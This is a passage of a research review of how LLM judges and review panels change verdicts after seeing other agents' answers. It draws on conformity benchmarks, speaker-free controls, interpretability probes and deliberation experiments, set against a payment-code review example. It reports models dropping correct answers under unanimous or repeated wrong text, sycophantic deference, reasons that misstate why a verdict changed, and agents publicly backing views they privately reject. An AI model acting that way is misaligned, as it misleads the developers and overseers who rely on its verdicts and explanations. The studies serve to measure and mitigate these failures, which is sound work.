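Bansal ran these dispositions on 50 code changes that people had already reviewed. The dispositions produced 601 findings and caught 46% of the issues the human reviewers had raised. On the 34 changes that also received a generic AI review from the same model, 51% of the dispositions' findings did not appear in the generic review. Many of these were about whether code should exist or would work in deployment.

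The 51% probably overstates what the dispositions contributed. The generic review was a single run of a short prompt, and a second run would also have produced some new findings. Bansal alone decided which findings matched, and also judged that none of the 601 was false, counting a finding as false only if the issue it described did not exist in the code. Trivial or debatable findings could therefore still count in the dispositions' favour.

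In the study, one pass produced the findings for all four dispositions, although Bansal describes the dispositions as independent and says they could run in parallel. When the model wrote as the Skeptic, its findings as the Cynic were already in its context. This may have reduced repetition, so the findings of four isolated reviewers might overlap more.

Bansal also had two models, Claude Opus and GPT Codex 5.3, review three code changes using the same dispositions. Both followed the prescribed structure throughout, but they agreed on only 39% of their findings. This suggests that a role can determine the form of a review while the model still influences which problems it reports. However, Bansal tested only three code changes and did not run either model a second time for comparison, so some of the disagreement could equally be ordinary variation between runs.

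## Why a model changes its verdict after seeing other verdicts

Suppose the security reviewer on the payment panel first works alone, finds the retry that charges a customer twice, and refuses the change. It then reads that the senior engineer and the sceptic have both approved, and approves too in its final verdict to the developer's program. The developer now has three approvals, and the value of the third depends on why the security reviewer changed its verdict.

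The model may have changed its verdict because of new evidence. For example, the engineer's review may have pointed to a check elsewhere in the code that blocks the second charge. The first verdict may also have been uncertain, so close to an approval that the model would have approved if asked again without seeing the other reviews. Another possibility is that the model deferred to the majority. This is conformity in the strict sense, in which a judge changes its verdict towards that of other judges because they hold it. Finally, the presence of the word "approve" in the context may have been enough to make the model more likely to write it, regardless of who the text said it came from.

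Only new evidence gives the developer a better reason to release the change. The final votes look the same whatever made the judge switch, so researchers have to separate the causes by controlling what the judge reads between its two answers.

### BenchForm

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, January 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early benchmark of conformity, and tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. In the baseline condition, the model answered alone. In the other four, six scripted agents answered before it. Under correct guidance, all six gave the right answer, and under wrong guidance, all six gave the same wrong one. In the trust condition, the agents were right in several earlier rounds and then agreed on a wrong answer in the last. In the doubt condition, they were wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last. Nobody told the model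 which answers were right.

The table covers the largest model in each of five series. It includes only the questions each model answered correctly alone, and shows the percentage of these that the model got wrong in each condition.

| Model | Wrong guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
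| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Mean | 23.5 | 31.3 | 47.2 |

The doubt column has the highest mean, but it doesn't measure conformity as defined above. In that condition, the model gave the right answer when alone, then chose a different one after the six agents gave the right answer too. Evidently, a record of errors in the context can lead a model to reject a group's answer. The wrong-guidance column is closest to the payment example, and the models lost between 10% and 40% of their right answers in that condition.

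Breaking the group's unanimity has had inconsistent effects. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a study of visual tasks in which models conformed less when even a small share of the other agents answered correctly. It also cites a study of multiple-choice questions in which most models conformed more when a single other agent answered correctly.

BenchForm's results don't separate the possible causes. Weng and colleagues didn't measure how often a model's answer changes when it is simply asked the same question twice, so some of the changed answers may have been unstable already. Every wrong answer also came from a named agent, so the results don't show whether the agent or the answer influenced the model. Finally, the model under test hadn't stated its own answer before reading the others', whereas a judge on a deliberating panel usually has.

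### A wrong answer with no speaker

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) removed the other agents from a conformity test but kept the answer those agents would have given. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. Each model answered, read a short inserted text and answered again. Hu and Qu always took the model's most probable option as its answer, so random word choice could not cause a change. In the main conditions, the inserted text was six lines asserting the wrong option to which the model had given the highest probability.

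| Text between the two answers | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| A wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| A wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| A wrong answer from named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| A wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

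The models abandoned two thirds of their right answers after seeing the bare line "The answer is B" repeated six times. Hu and Qu call this rate the speaker-free floor. Attributing the lines to numbered people lowered the rate, and attributing them to an expert panel raised it by only 12.9 percentage points, to 79.4%. The floor was almost the same when each line had different wording (65.9%), and it stayed high for two of the models when they could not see the answer options (75.4%). Reporting only the 79.4% would therefore overstate the experts' influence, because the text produces most of the effect without them.

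Repeating one opinion can also have the effect of a majority. In a smaller test on two of the models, six copies of one unattributed line overturned 74.7% of correct answers, while six different named speakers overturned 62.7%. A single unattributed line overturned 91.6%. If a panel's messages quote or summarise earlier verdicts, one approval may therefore appear several times in a judge's context and influence it as several approvals would.

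A model could take an unattributed line as a hint from whoever wrote the prompt, so the line may not really lack a speaker. Hu and Qu acknowledge that the models may treat the text as evidence, and one of their controls suggests that they do. When a short phrase described the same lines as an unrelated random string, the share of abandoned answers fell from 97.0% to 52.0% in the two models tested, though a judge that weighed evidence well would have ignored a random string.

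All six models are small, and the evidence on the effect of size is mixed. Hu and Qu found that among Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones gave up more right answers. Weng and colleagues found that Qwen2 was more independent at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion. Neither result shows how large the floor is in a current commercial model.

### Changes that happen without other judges

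*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different control to account for uncertainty, since an unsure model may change its answer even without seeing others. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 exam questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: with no other answers in view, with the other copies' answers, and with their answers and reasoning. Each copy started from the same first answer in all three conditions, so the researchers could check whether a copy that switched after seeing the others' answers would have switched anyway.

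The copies changed 37.0% of their answers with nothing new to read, 46.9% after seeing the others' answers, and 50.6% after also seeing the reasoning. Of the changes made after seeing only the others' answers, 55.1% came from copies that also changed their answer with nothing new to read, though not always to the same one.

Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if a copy kept its answer when reconsidering alone and then switched to an answer that another copy had given. This happened in 960 of 3,277 eligible cases, or 29.3%. In 349 of them the copy went from wrong to right, in 295 from right to wrong, and in 316 from one wrong answer to another. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of whether the other judges helped.

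The 37.0% applies to questions on which copies of one model had already disagreed, so it overstates how often GPT-4o changes an answer in general. The rate also depends heavily on the model. On the same benchmark, without seeing other answers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. On a different set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when the prompt neutrally asked it to answer again and 16.7% when the prompt told it to reconsider.

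Even the stricter figure of 29.3% may be partly due to chance. Pairs of identical GPT-4o calls on that second set gave different answers 22.4% of the time, so a copy that keeps its answer in one repeat might change it in another.

### Reasons from other judges

Unlike a bare vote, which shows only that somebody disagrees, an argument can supply a fact that the judge had missed. However, models don't reliably distinguish good arguments from bad ones. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a right answer as its own and had a single peer favour a wrong one, using 500 cases chosen because the model seemed easy to mislead. GPT-4o adopted the peer's answer 64.4% of the time when it came alone, 78.2% when it came with generic text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87.0% when it came with a plausible but false argument about the question.

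The generic text had no such effect on the two newer models. Compared with a plain assertion that the wrong answer was correct, it made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt that answer and barely affected Qwen3-Plus. The false argument was the most persuasive message for all three models. An engineer persona that wrongly claims the payment provider discards duplicate charges is therefore more likely to mislead the panel than one that only approves.

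Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how different parts of another agent's message shift a model's preference in *Who Convinced Whom?*. On Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning without the final answer shifted the preference about twice as much as the final answer without the reasoning. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because an argument usually makes its conclusion obvious even without the final answer.

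One experiment tested whether a model works through other agents' arguments before it switches its answer. Researchers interrupted agents that had read the others' messages but not yet written any reasoning, and forced them to answer. Among the agents that eventually changed their answer, 65.4% already gave the new one when interrupted. When agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing others' messages, the figure was 22.3%. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% and 35.4%) and large again in Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% and 12.6%). In many of these cases, the reasoning an agent wrote after reading the others' messages can't have been what changed its answer. A thorough explanation for a revised verdict is therefore weak evidence that the judge re-examined the item.

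### Votes with no right answer

In all these experiments the other agents' answers could be useful information, since the questions had right answers. In social psychology, informational conformity means following a group because it may know better, and normative conformity means following it to be accepted or to avoid conflict. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, April 2026) looked for normative conformity by using a question with no right answer.

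Each model played one of 20 people at a meeting choosing whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt assigned the model a preference for one fruit and described the people it had consulted as preferring the other. One sentence then described the ballot as either secret or public, with each person's vote visible to everyone. Four of the six models voted with the others more often when the ballot was public.

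Five models conformed more when told that the vote would count in a performance review, including GPT-5.1, which had hardly reacted to the public ballot. Five models also conformed more when told that the others had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting, a test of informational conformity.

These results show that a description of the social situation can change a vote without adding information about the choice. A model that continues a story about a staff meeting may vote as a person in that story would, so the results don't show that the models want approval. The assigned preference was also arbitrary, whereas a reviewer that has found a bug has a reason to keep its verdict.

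Bito and colleagues also compared how the public ballot and the others' better knowledge changed the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B. The changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers, which might mean that the two kinds of conformity work differently inside the model. The researchers describe this analysis as ongoing, and some of the difference could arise simply because one prompt mentions ballots and the other mentions wall colours.

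### Traces of the first answer

Asking a model why it changed its answer doesn't reliably establish the reason, because models differ greatly in how often they acknowledge the influence of others. Weng and colleagues asked two models about cases in which the models had followed the group. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in 7 of 260. *MAEBE* (2025) found a similar spread in group discussions. Claude attributed its convergence to peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses, and Gemini in 0.2%. Hu and Qu knew that inserted text had caused the changes in their experiment, but the models usually attributed them to the content of the question.

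Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the models instead. They used questions that require an intermediate fact, such as the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", which appears nowhere in the conversation. After the model answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave a wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again. (Three of the four models never gave in on capital cities, so the results come mostly from other subjects, such as the country of a person's birth city.)

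Ni and Zou applied the Jacobian lens at the moment the model began its second answer. This method estimates from a model's internal state which words it is poised to produce. They checked whether the original intermediate fact was among the top 100 candidates, and subtracted the result for an unrelated place or institution. A reading of 0 means the original fact appeared no more often than the unrelated place or institution, and 1 is the maximum. They repeated the test with the model's own first answer hidden. The readings in the table cover only cases in which the model gave in.

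| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Gave in, first answer hidden | Reading, visible | Reading, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Even when its first answer was hidden, every model represented "Spain", or its equivalent, in a substantial share of the cases in which it gave the group's answer. In those cases, it must therefore have worked out the fact again from the question. A panel can state agreement while one of its judges is still computing an unstated premise that points to a different verdict.

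But a model can represent a fact without believing it. It may work out "Spain" simply because the question calls for it, even if nothing later in the computation uses the result. Ni and Zou tested this by pushing the models' internal states towards the original fact. In Qwen3.5-4B, the most effective push restored the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated fact. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and the push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou chose the strength of the push after seeing the results, so these figures are exploratory.

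A low reading is even weaker evidence, because the fact can become undetectable without any change of opinion. When a coordinator ordered the models to report a particular answer, they complied almost every time, and the reading was 0.04 or less in three of the four models, although no other agent had persuaded them of anything. The readings also depend on the cut-off. With only the top 10 candidates, they fall to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models.

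Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it could not, but Llama-3.1-8B gave in less often with its answer hidden. In a related result, Batra and colleagues found that all three models they tested gave the same text more weight when the prompt labelled it as their own earlier response. How often a judge gives in may therefore depend on whether the developer's program includes the judge's first verdict when it asks for the second.

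### Human feedback as a possible cause

After learning to predict text, most chat models go through further training that rewards responses people prefer. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that this training could explain conformity, because it rewards cooperation and deference to what is in the context. Models trained this way are known to be sycophantic, meaning they sometimes agree with a user at the expense of the truth, and they might do the same with other agents. *LLMs Trust Their Own* points out that the analogy is imperfect, because a user states an opinion directly to the model, whereas the other agents only agree among themselves.

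The speaker-free floor seems to count against this explanation, since the models followed lines that nobody had asked them to agree with. But training that rewards a model for using whatever is in its prompt could also produce the floor. So could learning to predict text, because a statement that appears six times in a document is likely to appear again. If human feedback is the main cause, a model that has only learned to predict text should change its verdict far less often than the finished version of the same model.

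None of the experiments described here compares conformity in models with and without instruction tuning. Weng and colleagues suspect that some models conform more than others because of differences in training data and alignment methods, but developers publish too little about their training to confirm this. Occhipinti and colleagues included both kinds of model in their study of demographic personas, so a similar study of conformity is feasible with open models.

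### The break-even condition

Whatever causes the changes, a developer can calculate whether they help. The correction rate is the share of wrong verdicts that a procedure puts right, and the corruption rate is the share of right verdicts that it makes wrong. If a share p of first verdicts is right, revision can correct only the remaining 1 − p and corrupt only the p, so

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × correction rate − p × corruption rate

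Suppose 80% of first verdicts are right, and revision corrects half of the wrong ones but makes 15% of the right ones wrong. Revision then adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 percentage points to accuracy and subtracts 0.8 × 0.15 = 12, so accuracy falls by two points, even though a wrong verdict is more than three times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to become wrong.

Revision leaves accuracy unchanged when the correction rate divided by the corruption rate equals p/(1 − p), where p is the judge's accuracy before revision. This ratio rises with accuracy because a more accurate judge has more correct verdicts to corrupt and fewer wrong ones to correct. At 80% accuracy, the correction rate has to be four times the corruption rate. At the 91% to 93% that Hossain and colleagues measured for three recent models, it has to be about 10 to 13 times as high.

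In the 3,277 cases where Hao and colleagues looked for conformity, the first answer was right in 1,466, or 44.7%. Seeing the others' answers led the copies to switch from right to wrong in 295 of these, a corruption rate of 20.1%, and from wrong to right in 349 of the other 1,811, a correction rate of 19.3%. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points only because more than half of the first answers were wrong. If 80% of the first answers had been right, the same two rates would have lowered accuracy by 12 points.

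In practice the rates wouldn't stay the same, because they depend on the other judges' verdicts. In almost half of the cases with a wrong first answer, no other copy had the right one. When at least one did, the correction rate was about 38%. Judges that are usually right would see correct answers from one another more often.

Two studies appear to conflict, probably partly because they measure changes differently. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that, compared with divided peers, unanimous wrong peers raise harmful changes much more than unanimous right peers raise beneficial ones. Hao and colleagues compared the rates themselves, adjusting for how many copies supported each answer, and found that a copy was about nine points more likely to adopt an available correct answer than to give up a correct answer of its own. In Hu and Qu's data, which used the same pool of questions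 as the first study, unattributed wrong lines overturned 66.5% of right answers and unattributed right lines corrected 63.1% of wrong ones. When a plain request to double-check is the baseline, the two increases are almost equal.

Shared errors reduce the benefit of revision for a persona panel. If three judges are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a judge that is wrong sees two correct verdicts 64% of the time. If the judges always err together, it never sees a correct one. A persona that misses the double charge is therefore less likely than an independent reviewer to see a verdict from a judge that caught it.

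### Why harmful changes are hard to filter

It is difficult to let judges revise their verdicts and block only the harmful changes, as *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, July 2026) explains. A change is harmful only if the first answer was right, so a filter would have to determine whether it was. If a program could do that reliably, the panel would be largely unnecessary.

The argument is nearly true by definition. It holds exactly for a judge that can only accept or reject, because any change from a wrong verdict then produces a right one. With more than two options, a judge can also move from one wrong answer to another, as happened in about a third of the conformity cases that Hao and colleagues counted. Hu's definition counts these changes as beneficial, even though the verdict is still wrong.

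How well a filter could work depends on how well a model's own signals separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu tested models' stated confidence, the probabilities they gave to their answers and their internal activity. Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six families of open models. Scores did not keep rising with model size. They also varied between sets of questions, and one 72-billion-parameter model scored 0.81 on one set and 0.67 on another. A filter based on confidence could block about 95% of harmful changes, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too.

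A classifier trained on the models' written reasons for changing their answers separated harmful from beneficial changes no better than chance, with a score of 0.46. Hu also adjusted a model's internal state along the direction that tracked whether its answer was correct. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, this altered how often they changed their answers, but moderate adjustments moved the rates of harmful and beneficial changes by amounts within five percentage points of each other.

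Hao and colleagues reached a similar result with a practical filter. From the first round of answers, they could predict fairly well which copies of GPT-4o would adopt another's answer, but not whether the switch would help. They prompted copies to judge independently in the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk of switching. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Accuracy in the highest-risk group rose, by 14.6 points, only when they used the answer key to restrict the intervention to copies that were right and had kept their answer when reconsidering alone.

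Hu's limit applies to signals that come from the model itself. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that a model facing a unanimous group has only two sources of information, its own answer and the group's. An instruction can make the model favour one of them, but it will then reject or accept the group's answers whether they are right or wrong. The model needs a third source, such as a derivation it can check, a retrieved document or a test result. In the payment example, the engineer's approval gives the security reviewer such information only if it comes with something the reviewer can verify, such as the line of code that blocks the second charge.

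## What discussion does to a panel's joint verdict

When the security reviewer changes its vote to match the senior engineer's and the sceptic's, the payment panel's verdict is still approval, but it is now unanimous instead of two to one. Discussion can therefore leave a panel's accuracy unchanged while removing the split vote that would have prompted the developer to look again.

In the earlier example of three independent judges, each right 80% of the time, a unanimous verdict was right 98.5% of the time and a majority verdict 89.6%. Without discussion, these judges split on 48% of code changes. The majority is right on only 80% of those, but the developer can see the split. If the judge in the minority always gives in during discussion, every verdict is unanimous but right only 89.6% of the time.

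To offset this loss, the majority verdict would have to be right more often after discussion than without it. Testing this requires comparing one judge, a vote by several isolated judges, and a vote by the same number of judges after discussion.

### One judge, isolated judges and judges that confer

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared discussion with isolated revision in teams of ten copies of one small model, without personas. In the discussions, each copy answered a question and then revised its answer twice, each time after reading the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning. The ten final answers went to a vote. Isolated copies received the same requests to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In another condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text has an effect regardless of its content.

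The table gives the percentage of correct answers. GSM-Hard has arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard has multiple-choice questions from five difficult subjects, such as college physics and formal logic.

| Questions and model | One copy | Ten isolated copies | Ten copies, unrelated text | Ten copies, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
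| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

Isolated copies were more accurate than discussing copies in every row, although the gaps for Llama could be due to chance. Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On the arithmetic problems, discussing copies of Qwen were more than twice as accurate as a single copy, but isolated copies did slightly better still, so a developer who compared discussion only with a single copy would wrongly attribute the gain to discussion.

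The models were small and their discussion was unguided. Each copy received only about 140 tokens of another's reasoning, so some arguments may have been cut off before the decisive step. The results can't show how larger models would do with full arguments.

### Three routes to a worse verdict

Bertalanič and Fortuna identify three ways in which the discussions failed. The first is what they call sycophantic conformity, in which copies adopted the most common answer from the previous round. The rate was 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard, but this is hard to interpret alone because copies of one model tend to give the same answer anyway. It is clearer to compare discussion with isolation. On average, 81.7% of the isolated copies agreed on the most common answer. Discussion raised this to 90.1%, while accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60.7%.

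Ministral failed differently on the arithmetic problems. Copies that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' reasoning, yet agreement was lower with discussion (42.3%) than in isolation (55.2%). Bertalanič and Fortuna call this contextual fragility, meaning that the added text disrupts the model's own reasoning. Ministral's accuracy also fell far below that of isolated copies when it read about unrelated problems, which suggests that the amount of text caused part of the drop.

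The third route is consensus collapse, in which the vote discards a right answer that some copy had given. At least one of Ministral's ten copies was right on 53.0% of the arithmetic problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. This gap overstates what a better procedure could recover, since a vote can't be used to pick out one right copy among ten. Lucky guesses also count towards the higher figure. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

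Bertalanič and Fortuna also argue that the vote cancelled gains by individual copies, because copies often corrected a larger share of their wrong answers than they spoiled of their right ones. But on MMLU-Hard, Qwen's copies corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 12.9% of right ones. At those rates, a judge that starts out right 60% of the time gains about as many right answers as it loses, so the vote may have had little gain to cancel.

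### Free discussion and forced agreement

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a larger model. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 decided which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true. The researchers instructed some copies to hold a true general belief about the topic and the others to hold a false one. One side always had one more judge than the other, and in half of the panels that side held the true belief. Every judge first read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of the statements. The judges then either voted or discussed the question among themselves.

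This design keeps overall accuracy near 50%, so only the differences between procedures matter. A single judge who read the debate was right 50.8% of the time. With three judges, a majority vote was right 53.8% of the time, and a vote weighted by the judges' stated confidence was right 55.3% of the time. After free discussion, the judges' individual verdicts were right 50.0% of the time. When the judges had to reach a consensus, their joint verdict was right 44.0% of the time, significantly less often than under any other panel procedure. The difference between the majority vote and free discussion could be due to chance.

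The forced consensus was also less accurate than a vote by the same panels just before the discussion, which would have been 49.0% accurate. The loss came from panels that started with a well-informed majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Free discussion changed many verdicts with almost no effect on overall accuracy. In the three-judge panels, discussion lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 84.7% among judges with the true belief and raised it from 3.9% to 15.3% among judges with the false belief. The two groups were the same size in total across the panels, so these changes nearly cancelled out. Judges in the minority changed their verdicts 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, these rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

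Carro and colleagues built some panels from five different models and also gave the judges demographic personas. In these mixed panels, with seven judges, discussion raised individual accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In seven-judge panels of identical copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Minority judges in the mixed panels gave in to the majority 11.1% of the time when they were right and adopted the right answer 27.8% of the time when they were wrong. Among identical copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

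The models and the personas changed together, so the gain can't be credited to either alone. Carro and colleagues didn't test a vote in the mixed panels. A majority vote of seven partly independent judges is usually more accurate than the average judge, so a vote before the discussion might have matched the 64.3%.

Discussion did not help people much either. In the human part of the study, groups that had read the debate were right 63.0% of the time before discussing it and 62.2% afterwards.

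### The choice of comparison

Two other studies reach opposite conclusions about panels that confer, largely because they compare them with different baselines. In *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026), five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, each drafted answers to 270 questions. The baseline was demanding, since GPT-4o read all five drafts and picked the best. The alternatives were a blind ranking by GPT-4o-mini, scoring against a rubric, and a debate in which a separate agent defended each draft before GPT-4o chose the winner.

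The baseline won 82.5% of the time, the debate 13.8%, the blind ranking 3.2% and the rubric 0.6%. However, GPT-4o graded the final comparison after it had already picked the baseline's draft as the best. The debate was the only alternative that also ended with GPT-4o's choice, and it did best of the three. A second grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4% of the comparisons. Kaushal and Singh report preferences rather than accuracy, and they didn't test a plain vote. Their result is a good reason to compare any discussion with simply choosing the best draft, but it doesn't show that discussion makes answers six times worse.

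The most favourable result comes from medicine. In March 2026, researchers gave 100 written ophthalmology cases to 12 models and to three councils, each with four different models. Council members answered separately and ranked one another's anonymised answers, and then a chair combined the answers and rankings into one response. The table compares each council with the average of individual models of the same type.

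| Type of model | Accuracy, individual | Accuracy, council | Harmful answers, individual | Harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary flagship | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Proprietary fast | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-source | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

The councils gave more accurate answers than the four models did on average, about half as many harmful ones, and more complete lists of possible diagnoses. But the best of the four models would be harder to beat than the average, and a simple vote by four different models would probably beat the average too. The procedure also differs from a debate because no member revised its answer after seeing the others', so none could abandon a right answer before the chair received it. The result supports combining separate answers from different models, but provides little evidence about one model debating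 itself under several personas.

### Strict and lenient judges in discussion

Evidence that personas lose some of their variety in discussion goes back to at least 2024. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) cites work by Taubenfeld and colleagues from that year as part of a growing literature in which agents become more alike during debate even when prompts give them specific personas. In Yao's experiment, detailed personas also added much less variety when they could read one another's answers.

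In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two judges running on the same model opposed roles, one strict and one lenient. The judges scored 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles from 1 to 5, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two. The study used six models, and the largest with a published size had 27 billion parameters.

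The table shows mean scores. The score for the two roles without discussion is the midpoint of the scores the strict and lenient judges gave alone.

| Procedure | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Strict and lenient, no discussion | 3.15 | 3.95 |
| Strict and lenient, after discussion | 2.90 | 3.83 |
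| Two neutral judges, after discussion | 3.25 | 3.96 |

Song and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to the strict role, since two neutral judges who discussed the work stayed close to a single judge. But for the summaries, averaging the two roles' scores without discussion would have given almost the same mean as one neutral judge, and the drop appeared only after the roles discussed the work. In both tasks, discussion moved the pair's score below the average of their separate scores, so the lenient judge changed its score more than the strict one did. Neither the mix of roles nor the discussion would have produced the whole effect alone.

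The wording of the instructions may explain part of this imbalance. The essay instructions allowed the strict judge to raise a score it had set too harshly, but required the lenient judge to lower any high score it had given without evidence. The summary instructions were more symmetrical, and the pair ended 0.12 points below the midpoint, compared with 0.25 for the essays.

The discussion also made the judges worse at ranking the work. A developer could correct uniformly low scores by adjusting the threshold, but no threshold can correct the ranking. On the essays, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.50 for one neutral judge and 0.42 for the discussing pair. On the summaries, it was 0.46 for the neutral judge and 0.41 for the pair. The strict judge alone ranked the work almost as well as the neutral one.

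Agreement between the two judges was a poor guide to accuracy. The strict and lenient versions of Qwen3.5-9B initially scored the essays a point apart. After one round of discussion they were within 0.09 of each other, but their scores were well below the human ones. The scores from Gemma 3 4B's two judges barely converged, and their average stayed close to the human mean.

Hiding the other judge's numbers while still showing its reasons increased the error in most models. Giving the two roles to different models didn't solve the problem either. In the worst pairing, with Qwen3.5-9B as the strict judge and Gemma 3 27B as the lenient one, the typical error on the essays was 1.14 points, compared with 0.64 and 0.53 when each model judged alone without a role.

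Discussion can move agents' views further apart. Flechtner reports on 1,980 discussions among groups of five agents about topics that human citizens' assemblies had considered. The agents rated statements about each topic and ranked possible policies before and after talking. Their views started about a third as diverse as those in the human assemblies and spread further apart during discussion, whereas people's views usually move closer together. Persona prompts did not reproduce the human pattern. These topics have no correct answers, so the extra spread can't show whether the agents were correcting one another's errors.

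### Whether "groupthink" is the right word

The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" in 1972 to explain flawed decisions by close-knit groups. *Exploring Collaboration Mechanisms for LLM Agents* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT agents, describes it as a tendency to value harmony and consensus over objective criticism of divergent views. The agents in the study conformed more in later rounds, which sometimes helped them and sometimes did not.

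Bertalanič and Fortuna apply the term "groupthink" to teams that reach high agreement on wrong answers. Janis described the same outcome, but the agreement alone doesn't show what caused it. Members of a human committee may keep quiet because they want to stay on good terms. But in Hu and Qu's experiment, which involved no group, repeating a wrong answer six times without attribution was enough to overturn most of the right answers.

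Conformity can also improve a group's decision. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), which compares groups of models with groups of people, conformity that spread useful information was associated with larger group gains, and harmful conformity with smaller ones. A simple formula based on an agent's previous choice, its first private choice and the average choice of its peers also described the models' changes better than people's.

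*GILCID* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) draws more directly on the psychological theory. It proposes five quantitative measures for groupthink and three phenomena that often accompany it: group polarization, in which discussion makes opinions more extreme; a spiral of silence, in which people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking; and pressure to conform. Its groups of language models showed human-like patterns, with systematic shifts in their decisions and the positions they expressed. The type of task and the group's size and authority all affected the results.

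Unspoken doubt is the part of groupthink that matters most to a review panel. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) examined an extreme form of it, pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a position but publicly support it because each believes the others agree with it. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a return to the office. The prompts gave 16 agents a private objection to the policy and four a sincere belief in it. YS also told the objectors that most people seemed to support the policy, and asked them to fit in.

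A program then searched the public statements for words of support or opposition. To check whether the agents were merely following instructions, YS removed the claim about other people's support, the request to fit in, or both. The table shows the percentage of objectors who did not oppose the policy in public.

| Model | Full prompt | No request to fit in | No claim of support | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
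| GPT-4o-mini | 64.2 | 52.4 | 62.7 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 65.2 | 84.1 | 66.1 |
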